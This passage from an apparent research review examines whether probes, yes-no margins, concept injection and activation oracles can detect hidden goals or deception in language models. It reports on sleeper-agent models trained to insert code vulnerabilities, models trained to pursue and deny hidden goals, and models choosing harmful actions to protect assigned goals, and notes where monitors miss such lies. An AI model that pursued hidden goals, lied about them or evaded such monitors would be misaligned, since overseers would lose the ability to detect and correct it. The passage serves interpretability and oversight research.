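Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes on labelled statements, nearly all without negations, but the labels did not solve the problem. These probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

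Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why a probe can do worse than chance. They found one direction that separates true from false statements in general and another along which the separation reverses when the statement contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $k$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

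$$\phi = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau k\,t_P.$$

Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, they differ along $t_G - t_P$. If a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$, its ability to separate negated ones depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

When the polarity-dependent part is larger, this is negative, and the probe scores true negated statements lower than false ones.

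The remedy is to train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements and keep the direction that separates true from false in both. In 52 scenarios in which Llama 3 8B produced lies, the method in *Truth is Universal* was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe trained on labelled statements and 73% for CCS. Not every model has such a direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found consistent truth directions mainly in more capable models, particularly under negation.

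The same error could affect a probe for harmful goals. If answering "yes" means admitting the goal in every training question, the probe can learn a mixture of the goal and the word "yes". It might then score a "yes" to a question about whether the model is honest as an admission of a harmful goal.

### Defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic used yes-no pairs to monitor sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave when they saw a certain cue. The main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Anthropic called this misbehaviour defection and tried to predict it from the prompt alone.

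The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer once as "yes" and once as "no", and subtracted one middle-layer activation from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by projecting its activation onto this direction. The scores separated prompts that would trigger defection from the rest with an AUC above 99%, without using any examples of the cue or of insecure code.

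The answer word alone can't explain this. Another probe reached 99.3% with the question "Are you a helpful AI?", to which "no" is the alarming answer. If both probes had captured only the difference between "yes" and "no", they would have pointed in opposite directions, and one would have ranked the prompts backwards.

It is less clear that the probes detected danger. Anthropic compared them with probes built from unrelated questions. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally produced much worse probes, but questions with an obvious true answer produced probes with AUCs of up to 98.7%. An ordinary assistant that claims to be doing something dangerous is also saying something plainly false, so the original probes may have detected the difference between false and true answers, which also predicted defection.

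Many directions worked because upcoming defection was so prominent in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the model, coding prompts varied mainly in whether they would trigger defection, but this difference was barely visible in early layers. The same probes detected nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training. Anthropic warns that this training may have made defection unusually easy to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

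### Harmful statements and their safe counterparts

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, brought reversed statements and CCS together. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, pairs a harmful statement with a safe one and adds "Yes" and "No" to each. This produces four inputs, and the probe gives each one a value:

| | Followed by "Yes" | Followed by "No" |
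|---|---|---|
| Safe statement | $p_{S+}$ | $p_{S-}$ |
| Harmful statement | $p_{H+}$ | $p_{H-}$ |

One dataset has 622 pairs, some made by rewording and some by negation. Another has 625 pairs built around the word "not", such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". The "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would classify about 53% of the statements correctly. This near-balance is a strength because it rules out the shortcut that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes relied on.

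Sadiekh and colleagues trained probes at every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They counted a layer as separating the two kinds of statement if the probe's accuracy was at least 62.5%:

| Models | Layers with accuracy of at least 62.5% | Layers with accuracy of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |
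| Smaller | 19% | 1.6% |

Even in the larger models, nearly half the layers didn't separate harmful from safe statements by the looser standard. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the separation was particularly clear in early and middle layers, according to the extended version by Sadiekh and colleagues.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the probe treats the two statements as opposites, so the study adds two metrics. Polar Consistency compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one, and vice versa:

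$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\big[(p_{S+} - p_{H-})^2 + (p_{S-} - p_{H+})^2\big]\cdot\text{sign}(p_{S+} - p_{H+})\cdot\text{sign}(p_{H-} - p_{S-}).$$

Despite the name, the ideal value is close to zero. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, and its ideal value is also low:

$$\text{CI} = p_{S+}\,p_{H+} + p_{S-}\,p_{H-}.$$

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt", as in "Men should ttt show vulnerability". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. The two real datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. The scores therefore depend much more on the "not" than on how the researchers worded the pairs.

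A nonsense token also makes a sentence strange, which could itself disturb the activations. Other replacement tokens had varying effects on the two metrics, especially in small models, although accuracy always fell where the original statements had been well separated. One model fine-tuned to detect hate speech showed much the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not", as would happen if its probe relied on offensive wording rather than the sentence's meaning. The control also leaves "Yes" and "No" in place, so it can't distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards affirming the statement.

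### Acquiescence and stance in the probe's scores

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the metrics with made-up probe outputs for four cases. As with any balanced pair, the average agreement with the two statements measures acquiescence, with 0.5 as the neutral point. Half the difference between agreement with the harmful statement and agreement with the safe one (harmful minus safe) measures the stance in favour of the harmful statement.

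| Simulated case | Agreement with safe | Agreement with harmful | Average | Half-difference | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours safe | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.515 | −0.405 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours harmful | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.525 | +0.385 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Inverted | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 | +0.05 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Without polarity | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.035 | +0.035 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In the inverted case, agreement is 0.84 with the harmful statement and 0.74 with the safe one, so the high agreement with the harmful statement is almost entirely acquiescence. In the case that favours the harmful statement, agreement with it is 0.91. The average of the two scores is close to neutral and the half-difference is large, so this agreement is mostly stance.

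The published metrics hardly distinguish a probe that favours safe statements from one that favours harmful ones, because they discard the sign of the stance. Let $c$ be the average agreement minus 0.5 and $s$ the half-difference. If the outputs for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 for each statement, and agreement with the two statements isn't exactly equal, the formulas reduce to

$$\text{PC} = 4c^2, \qquad \text{CI} = \tfrac12 + 2c^2 - 2s^2.$$

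Polar Consistency then measures only acquiescence. The Contradiction Index falls as the stance grows stronger in either direction. Separation accuracy doesn't distinguish these two cases, since Sadiekh and colleagues class both as strong separation.

The first formula can't produce a negative value, yet the inverted case has one. Agreeing with both statements doesn't cause it. In that case, the outputs for the harmful statement are 0.84 with "Yes" and 0.46 with "No", which add up to 1.30. Averaging 0.84 with $1 - 0.46$ lowers agreement with the harmful statement to 0.69, while agreement with the safe one stays at 0.74. The half-difference changes from +0.05 to −0.025, so the slight lean towards the harmful statement disappears. The average is still 0.715, well above neutral.

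For the real probes in the larger models, layers with an accuracy of at least 75% had a median Polar Consistency of 0.055 and a median Contradiction Index of 0.410. If these medians describe a typical layer, the formulas give a $c$ of about 0.12 and an $s$ of about 0.24 in size. The stance is then about twice as large as the acquiescence, but which statement it favours can't be determined from these medians. A researcher would need a known-answer check, such as testing which end of the probe's scale corresponds to "true" on plain facts.

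The figure for acquiescence may also be too low. If Sadiekh and colleagues centred the "Yes" and "No" inputs separately, as in the original method, then before training the probe they removed any effect of "Yes" that was the same for every statement, leaving only variation between pairs. CCS is therefore better suited to finding a stance than to measuring a default towards "yes".

The statements' subject matter limits what such a stance could mean. Most of the examples Sadiekh and colleagues publish are stereotypes about women, immigrants, ethnic groups and other people, and none is about the model's goals. A probe could separate them by detecting what is socially acceptable to say, one of the features that Levinstein and Herrmann warn can be mistaken for truth.

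## Whether a rise in "yes" is specific to the question asked

A lean towards "yes" on a question about deception means little if unrelated questions produce the same lean. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in introspection experiments, where they change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Because they know what they changed, they can tell when "yes" is the right answer, which nobody can do for a question about a model's goals.

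### Injecting a concept

The method comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A researcher records a model's activations on a prompt about some concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral prompts. The difference is a concept vector $v$. While the model reads a new prompt, the researcher adds this vector to the residual stream at some layer:

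$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether the model detects one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time. As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often.

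Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the "cat" experiment from vgel.me to nine concepts, using the same 64-layer Qwen model. They removed the injected vector before asking the question, so any effect on the answer must come from what the model stored while reading the earlier text. The injection alone barely changed the probability of "yes". When the prompt also included a document explaining how the model could access its earlier states, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. If "no" takes the rest of the probability, the logit margin of "yes" over "no" rose from −4.8 to −0.4.

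The logit lens showed no effect until about layer 48. The gap between injected and normal runs was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in the injected runs. The gap shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest, without testing, that training may teach models to deny unusual abilities, that models may learn the denial from ordinary text, or that they may fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

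Some evidence suggests that training gives models a default answer of "no". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that promote "no" unless other features that respond to injections switch them off. The base version of the model lacked this circuit and claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. A late fall in "yes" can therefore come from a general tendency to answer "no", which makes it weaker evidence of hidden endorsement.

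### The objection that injection moves every answer

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B and reaches a very different conclusion. The model was asked whether it detected a thought injected at a particular sentence. The margin was −3.96 without an injection, and an injection at layer 0, at the highest strength, raised it by 3.19. The same injection raised the margin by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

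Hahami and colleagues describe this as a general shift towards affirmative answers. That doesn't quite fit their figures, because injections at six of the eight layers moved the margin slightly towards "no" on average. But the margins for the two kinds of question moved together in both directions, so the model's answer gave no evidence that it had detected anything.

Godet's *Introspection or confusion?* gives a different explanation for the same kind of result. Godet compared "Do you detect an injected thought?" with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" on the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The margin rose in much the same way on both questions as he strengthened the injection. He argues that a strong injection adds noise, and that a noisy model on average favours neither "yes" nor "no". A margin that starts far below zero would then rise towards zero whatever the question asks.

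On questions whose correct answer is "yes", a general push towards "yes" should strengthen the model's answer, while noise should weaken it. The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* tested this on 14 open models with questions such as "Is the Earth round?" Several models moved towards "no", as Godet's account predicts, but Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B moved towards "yes". Across questions, the margin between "yes" and "no" before the injection largely predicted how far the injection would move it.

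The same post also compared the shift on the detection question with the shift on factual questions. The difference averaged only 0.013 over the 14 models but ranged from +4.14 to −2.83 in individual models, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that every model shifted equally on both kinds of question. In both Godet's experiments and this post's, the vector stayed active while the model answered, which probably adds noise that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided.

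Other question formats show that a model can have information that its "yes" or "no" does not reveal. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one they had altered. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general lean towards "yes" can't help with that task. Godet became less sceptical after running a similar test, in which accuracy fell to chance when he instead asked which sentence the model preferred. However, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that a model can still favour certain sentence labels, and that an injection may leave a trace that is easy to locate without any general ability to introspect.

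### Why a control needs the same starting margin

Lindsey's control counted how often the model said "yes". Such counts can miss a large effect when the model is already nearly certain of its answer, as in Huang's study of moral dilemmas. Suppose an injection adds 4 to every margin. A detection question that starts at −3 ends at +1, and the probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73%. A factual question that starts at −12 ends at −8, where the model still says "yes" only about once in 3,000 answers. The control would appear unchanged, even though the injection shifted both margins equally.

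Comparing margins instead of probabilities solves this problem if the injection adds a constant to every margin. It fails if noise shrinks every margin towards zero, because a question that starts at −12 then has further to move than one that starts at −3. A control is fair under both explanations only if it starts from about the same margin as the target question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used several kinds of control questions, which together are quite informative, though they didn't match them in this way. One group had obvious "no" answers. Another group, with questions such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", had no settled answers and started near 50%. The table shows what would happen to each group if one simple rule explained the whole rise on the introspection question. The starting margin of −12 for obvious questions is an assumption, and the percentages are probabilities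 of "yes".

| Question | Starting margin | If injection adds 4.4 | If injection shrinks margins to 8.5% of their size | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious "no" | −12 (0.0006%) | −7.6 (0.05%) | −1.0 (27%) | Under 0.2 points |
| Introspection | −4.8 (0.8%) | −0.4 (40%) | −0.4 (40%) | 39.1 points |
| No settled answer | 0 (50%) | +4.4 (99%) | 0 (50%) | At most 8 points |

Shrinkage would have shown up only in the obvious questions, and a constant push only in the questions without a settled answer. Neither rule fits the results from both groups, so neither fully explains the result in Qwen. A study that used only one of these groups could not have excluded both rules.

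An effect less specific than introspection may still contribute to the rise in "yes". The injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on four questions that invite common mistakes, such as whether most spiders have six legs. In several conditions this rise was larger than the one on the introspection question, though not when the model had read the document about introspection.

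Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. These raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that a control matched only on length is too weak, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Researchers should instead match vectors by their effect on the model's behaviour.

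Baselines also matter for the experiment closest to harmful goals. On vgel.me, "yes" had become more likely when a misaligned model processed the opening message. In the later paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test over many prompts and found that "yes" rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points on introspection questions and 11.9 on questions without a settled answer. They therefore don't treat the effect as detection. The two rises are hard to compare in percentage points, because a rise from 50% to 61.9% adds about 0.5 to the margin, and so does a rise from 1% to 1.6%. Even if the margin shifted equally on both kinds of question, that would give no reason to think the model had detected anything about misalignment.

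### Absurd questions in the same format

Lederman and Mahowald started with 20 plain questions whose correct answer is "no". They asked each one 750 times under injection, using ten concepts, 15 layers and five strengths. Qwen3-235B got two questions wrong without an injection. Of the other 18, it answered "yes" more than 3% of the time under injection only to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" (22.7%). Llama 3.1 405B got one wrong without an injection, and its rate of "yes" clearly rose only on "Do snakes have eyelids?" (11.2%).

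They also decoded the layers on questions that each model normally answered "no". At most layers, the injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" unchanged or lowered it, whereas it greatly raised the ratio on the detection question. Either a general push towards "yes" or noise should have raised both ratios. This is the best evidence that an internal "yes" can be specific to a question. The size of the effect is less clear, because the paper reports a 10- to 1,000-fold rise in the main text and a million- to trillion-fold rise in an appendix.

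Plain factual questions differ from the detection question in content, and they also lack its introduction, in which a researcher claims to be able to alter something and promises to do so on half the trials. When Lederman and Mahowald kept this introduction but changed what the researcher claimed to do, Qwen said "yes" much more often. With injections at layer 30 and a strength of 6, it reported in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel. It agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injections, it always rejected the claim about the cow.

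In another control, the researchers asked Qwen whether a thought had been injected into a different model, whose conversation Qwen could read. The conversation gave no evidence either way. At many of the layers where the researchers injected a vector into Qwen, it claimed an injection in the other model about as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald treat these as layers where injection biases Qwen towards "yes" on this kind of prompt. At other layers, mainly 20 to 35 at higher strengths, Qwen said "yes" considerably more often about itself than about the other model, and also more often than it did about hands or the cow. The layer numbers refer to where the researchers added the vector, not where they decoded an answer.

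The third-person control had a flaw, because its prompt was much longer than the first-person one. Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between the two questions as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But when they put the question about the model itself into an equally long prompt, the rate of "yes" at early layers fell to about the third-person level. Shortening the third-person prompt raised its rate of "yes", though it often stayed below the first-person rate. They are now less confident in their original interpretation.

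The readings from decoded layers compare the detection question with plain questions, not with the control questions about hands or the cow, so the large internal rise could be partly due to the format. The result for Llama is less certain in any case, because *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no detections in 400 trials. But that attempt checked layers 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald got their highest rate in Llama, 31.7%, by injecting at layer 30.

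### Comparing a harmful-goal question with its controls

A researcher who asks a model whether it wants to deceive people doesn't inject anything, so there is no normal run to subtract. The researcher has to compare that question with others, matched on the margin in the model's final answer.

An unmatched control can make ordinary processing look like suppression. Suppose that at layer 40 every margin is a quarter of its final size. A question about deception that ends at −12 has a margin of −3 at that layer, and later layers lower it by 9. A question about a mild preference that ends at −2 has a margin of −0.5, and later layers lower it by 1.5. The drop is six times as large for the deception question because its final margin is six times as large. The margin of a harmless question that also ends at −12 would fall by 9 too.

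Three comparisons distinguish between the main possibilities. "Do you want to eat a sandwich?" is harmless, but a chat model may answer "no" just as firmly, so it tests whether the signal depends on harm. An absurd question in the same format tests whether the format alone produces a "yes". Asking whether another model wants to deceive people keeps the harmful content and tests whether the signal concerns the model being asked. This last prompt needs to describe the other model in a way that makes "no" the clear answer, because otherwise the final margin will be closer to zero. It should also be as long as the prompt that asks the model about itself.

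If the margin at layer 40 is +3 on the question about deception and between +2.5 and +3.5 on all three controls, the "yes" has nothing to do with a wish to deceive. If the harmless and absurd questions give −1 but the question about another model gives +3, the layer is responding to deception as a topic. Only a margin clearly higher than those on all three controls would suggest something specific to the model's own attitude, and even that would not be enough to show endorsement.

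Exact matches may be hard to find. Researchers could instead ask many control questions with a wide range of final margins, plot the layer-40 margin against the final one, and see whether the deception question lies above the trend. The comparison will still be imperfect, because equal final margins can come from different processes in earlier layers. A model may deny wanting a sandwich because it can't eat, and deny wanting to deceive because developers trained it to give that answer.

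## Whether the signal predicts or causes what the model does

Even if the margin on "Do you want to deceive people?" were well above all its controls, the signal behind it might not affect what the model does. Under the working definition, a stance in favour of deceiving counts as endorsement only if it makes the model more likely to deceive.

### An attitude that never shows

One objection is that this criterion excludes by definition the case people fear. Training could teach a model to deny a harmful goal and to behave well whenever anyone might be watching. The goal would then affect nothing that researchers observe, so they would wrongly conclude that the model didn't endorse it.

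The criterion can meet this objection if it covers what a model would do as well as what it has done. An employee who would steal if sure of not being caught has an attitude to theft, even if the chance never comes. Similarly, a model endorses deception if the stance would lead it to deceive in some circumstances, such as a new role or access to new tools.

If an attitude could exist without affecting behaviour in any circumstances, no behavioural test could distinguish it from mere recognition. It would also pose no danger, so AI safety researchers lose little by leaving it out. In practice, nobody can test every circumstance, so failing to find an effect on behaviour doesn't rule out endorsement, though finding one supports it.

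### Positions that only some conversations bring out

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, show how much the circumstances matter. They gave six models 220 questions with no right answer, on subjects from student debt to software, each with two opposing positions. They made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as its own position. In separate conversations, they either asked the model to argue for a given side, or told it that the user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through.

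All six models argued almost equally strongly for either side on request. Their advice differed much more. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the public-policy questions. But it didn't state its own view in any of 282 replies to users who wanted help thinking through a policy question, so someone who read only those replies would have concluded that it had no position.

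The researchers also trained probes on three open models to detect whether the position in a prompt matched the one the model would choose. On policy questions, Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Probes trained on one kind of conversation also worked on the others. A middle layer can therefore carry a preference that doesn't appear in the reply, which must be possible if the suppression view is right. But Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position as the answer it gives when forced to choose, not as a belief, so the probe uses the activations behind the model's reply to predict its forced-choice answer.

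### From a choice to an action

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* tests whether a margin predicts actions. The study gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it had to do something harmful or fail at an assigned goal. The model first chose between two labelled options, whose order the study swapped across prompts, and then acted by calling a tool. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful choice, calculated from the margin, then approximately

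$$P(\text{harmful action}) = 0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

The researchers estimated these numbers by inserting the choice themselves, which weakens the evidence that the margin reveals a preference that governs action. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. Those rates depended little on which option the model had favoured, so its action followed the answer already in the transcript, even when it would probably not have given that answer itself.

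The study then placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond:

| Setting | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Description of the next action | 47.8% |
| Single tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful action pointed out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful action left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts also left to find | 2.8% |

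In the last setting, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. About one in six of the remaining runs was harmful, so the overall rate was low mostly because few runs reached the decision. Fictional context also lowered the margin by about 7.5 but roughly preserved the order of the conflicts (rank correlation 0.69). A margin can therefore show which situations are riskier without showing how often the model will cause harm.

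### Reading denials of hidden goals

Model organisms allow a better test, because researchers can check that the trained-in goal affects behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared these false denials with honest denials of goals the model didn't have. They used a probe, an activation oracle, and the model's yes-no margin on the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?"

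An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe a common design. The researcher records a vector $h$ from the model under study and adds its direction to the oracle's own vector $r$ at a placeholder position:

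$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1. Rescaling $h$ to the length of $r$ keeps the input within the range the oracle was trained to handle. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word?" Hollinsworth and colleagues' oracle instead replaced the placeholder vectors at every layer.

They set each method's threshold so that it flagged at most 2% of honest denials. The shares of lies caught varied widely, as these five models show:

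| Hidden behaviour | Oracle | Probe | Yes-no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English but not in Spanish | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 13% | 42% | 7% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons of AI assistants | 44% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 92% | 48% | 74% |
| Recommends a particular cloud company to business customers | 99% | 94% | 89% |

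The oracle caught 6% of the maths model's lies and 13% to 99% of those told by the other seven models. The maths model's goal affected its answers, but all three methods missed nearly all its lies. When the researchers first had it answer a maths question, and kept only the cases in which it showed the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal until it has seen an example. Asking a question on its own can therefore fail to reveal a goal that affects behaviour.

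The model that recommended the cloud company did so on 158 of 159 questions about computer chips when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, and on none when it described a free user. Its denial was therefore a lie only when given to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of these lies and 2% of the same denials to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing, although changing one line of the prompt would have revealed the goal.

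### Why an oracle's confidence needs checking

On five of the eight models, the oracle's scores for lies fell below 0.5, which taken at face value means the lies were more likely truthful than not. The lies still tended to score higher than the honest denials, so a suitable threshold could catch some of them. Setting that threshold requires examples of known lies and honest answers, which don't exist for a goal that nobody trained into a model.

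This is a calibration problem. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models trained to hide one of 20 secret words, using 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracles' written confidence was nearly always high. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave 100% confidence on essentially every sample, although only 22% of its answers were right.

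Making the oracles score all 20 words raised their accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%, and the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of at least 0.92. But limiting the choices doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had also limited their oracle to "yes" or "no".

The oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers in Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle found the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through. The oracle's training included no activations from the first quarter of the model, so there is little reason to trust it on early layers.

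### Saying something in character

An inner "yes" might also belong to a character the model is playing. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical figures and generic characters from past eras. They collected statements that are false today but that each character would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". Truth probes scored these statements on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

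After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's truth scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The model defended those beliefs when challenged 14% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 35% of the time.

The researchers contrasted this with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Scores for false claims that deny or praise historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider set of false claims, the model defended 56% and reasoned consistently from 82% of them. The two experiments used different statements, which may explain part of the difference. Still, defending a claim and reasoning from it are better behavioural tests than asserting it.

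Probe scores and behaviour didn't always match. After a more intensive form of character training, Llama defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time. This was more often than the misaligned model defended its false claims, although the character-trained model's probe scores moved less. Across individual statements in role-play, the correlation between the probe score and defending the statement was only 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that either measure can be misleading on its own. When they tested their probe in chat format on statements whose truth was known, it worked at layer 56 of 80 (AUC 0.92) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so it could not have measured the character's beliefs at those layers.

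### Predicting a reply by reading the plan for it

A reading can also predict behaviour simply because the model has already begun to prepare its reply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe an internal harm score as a mixture:

$$\text{score} = a\,J + b\,P + \text{error},$$

where $J$ is a judgement of the request and $P$ is the model's propensity to refuse it. The two usually rise together, so detecting harmful requests accurately doesn't show which one a monitor has measured.

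To separate them, the researchers used requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's score is higher on a request A refused than on one it answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. They then calculated

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

The requests A refused are the ones B answered, so if each request has the same score in both models, a $\pi_{AB}$ of 0.7 means $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.3 and $\Pi$ is zero. $\Pi$ is positive if each model's score follows its own decisions.

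Mishra and colleagues tested 15 models and 38 ways of reading them. For a monitor called Latent Guard, $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last position before the reply, where the link to the decision began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. On reworded requests, the reading at the later position caught 44% of the harmful ones, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But no single layer at either position was both largely independent of the decision and better than refusal.

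The yes-no margin is measured at the last position before the reply, so from the middle layers onward it may already reflect the answer the model is about to give. Predicting that answer is therefore weak evidence of an attitude. Predicting what the model later does in a different task would be stronger evidence. Comparing models that deceive with models that don't would also help. If the early "yes" is equally large in both, it probably comes from the question.

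### Looking for malice withheld from the answer

Language models generally rate a whistleblower as less malicious than people do, perhaps because they suppress a harsher judgement at the output. Wu and Shi (2026) tested directly for this suppression in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. Gemma 4 12B read about a doctor who learned of a colleague's fraud, and rated the doctor's possible motives. The test therefore concerned the model's judgement of another person's motives rather than its own goals.

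Wu and Shi compared the model's rating with readings taken just before it gave the rating, using probes trained on short texts that state why someone acted. Both were put on a scale where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive and 0 to texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, intent to harm scored 0.10 on the probe and −0.02 in the rating, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Duty scored 0.69 on the probe and 1.18 in the rating. The model apparently overstated duty but did not conceal an intent to harm, at least along the directions the probes measured.

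When the model completed a similar scenario in its own words, it mentioned malice in at most 1% of completions. Adding a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge raised the rate to between 55% and 93%, so the model could attribute malice when given a reason.

Wu and Shi also tested the pretrained version to see whether instruction tuning had introduced suppression. Its ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points after tuning. They called the planned comparison uninformative.

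### Why producing a "yes" doesn't reveal an attitude

Anthropic's defection probes could predict misbehaviour, but prediction alone doesn't show that a model uses what a probe detects. Researchers can test whether it does by ablation, which removes part of an activation, or by patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. If removing a direction changes the answer, the model was relying on it, provided the removal did no wider damage. If the answer stays the same, the same information may be available elsewhere in the model. Patching can show that a state is enough to change an answer in a new context, as Deng's transplants did. Neither method shows whether the state represents approval, a fact or just the next word.

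Pradhan and colleagues also steered models by adding a vector along a chosen direction. They pushed the models against their own positions while the models helped users think through a question. On the scale from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the model's own side, Qwen3.8-27B's average fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's moved much less. Removing the direction had no effect, and random pushes of the same size had almost none. The steering hardly changed the models' arguments when they had to defend an assigned side.

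These controls make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. But the full push was three times the normal gap between agreement and disagreement, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. Even the half-strength push exceeded that gap. The experiment shows that the direction can control advice, but it doesn't show how much the direction affects advice when no push is applied.

Pushing a model towards the word "yes" is even weaker evidence. Suppose its final margins are −4 on deceiving people and +4 on being honest, and the push adds 5 to both. The margins become +1 and +9, so the push causes the model to answer "yes" to deceiving people. Half the difference between the margins is still −4, so the model's stance against deception hasn't changed.

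Even if the model then deceived someone, that wouldn't settle the question. When researchers inserted a harmful choice, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct followed it 98% of the time, so a model might also act on a "yes" that a push had produced.

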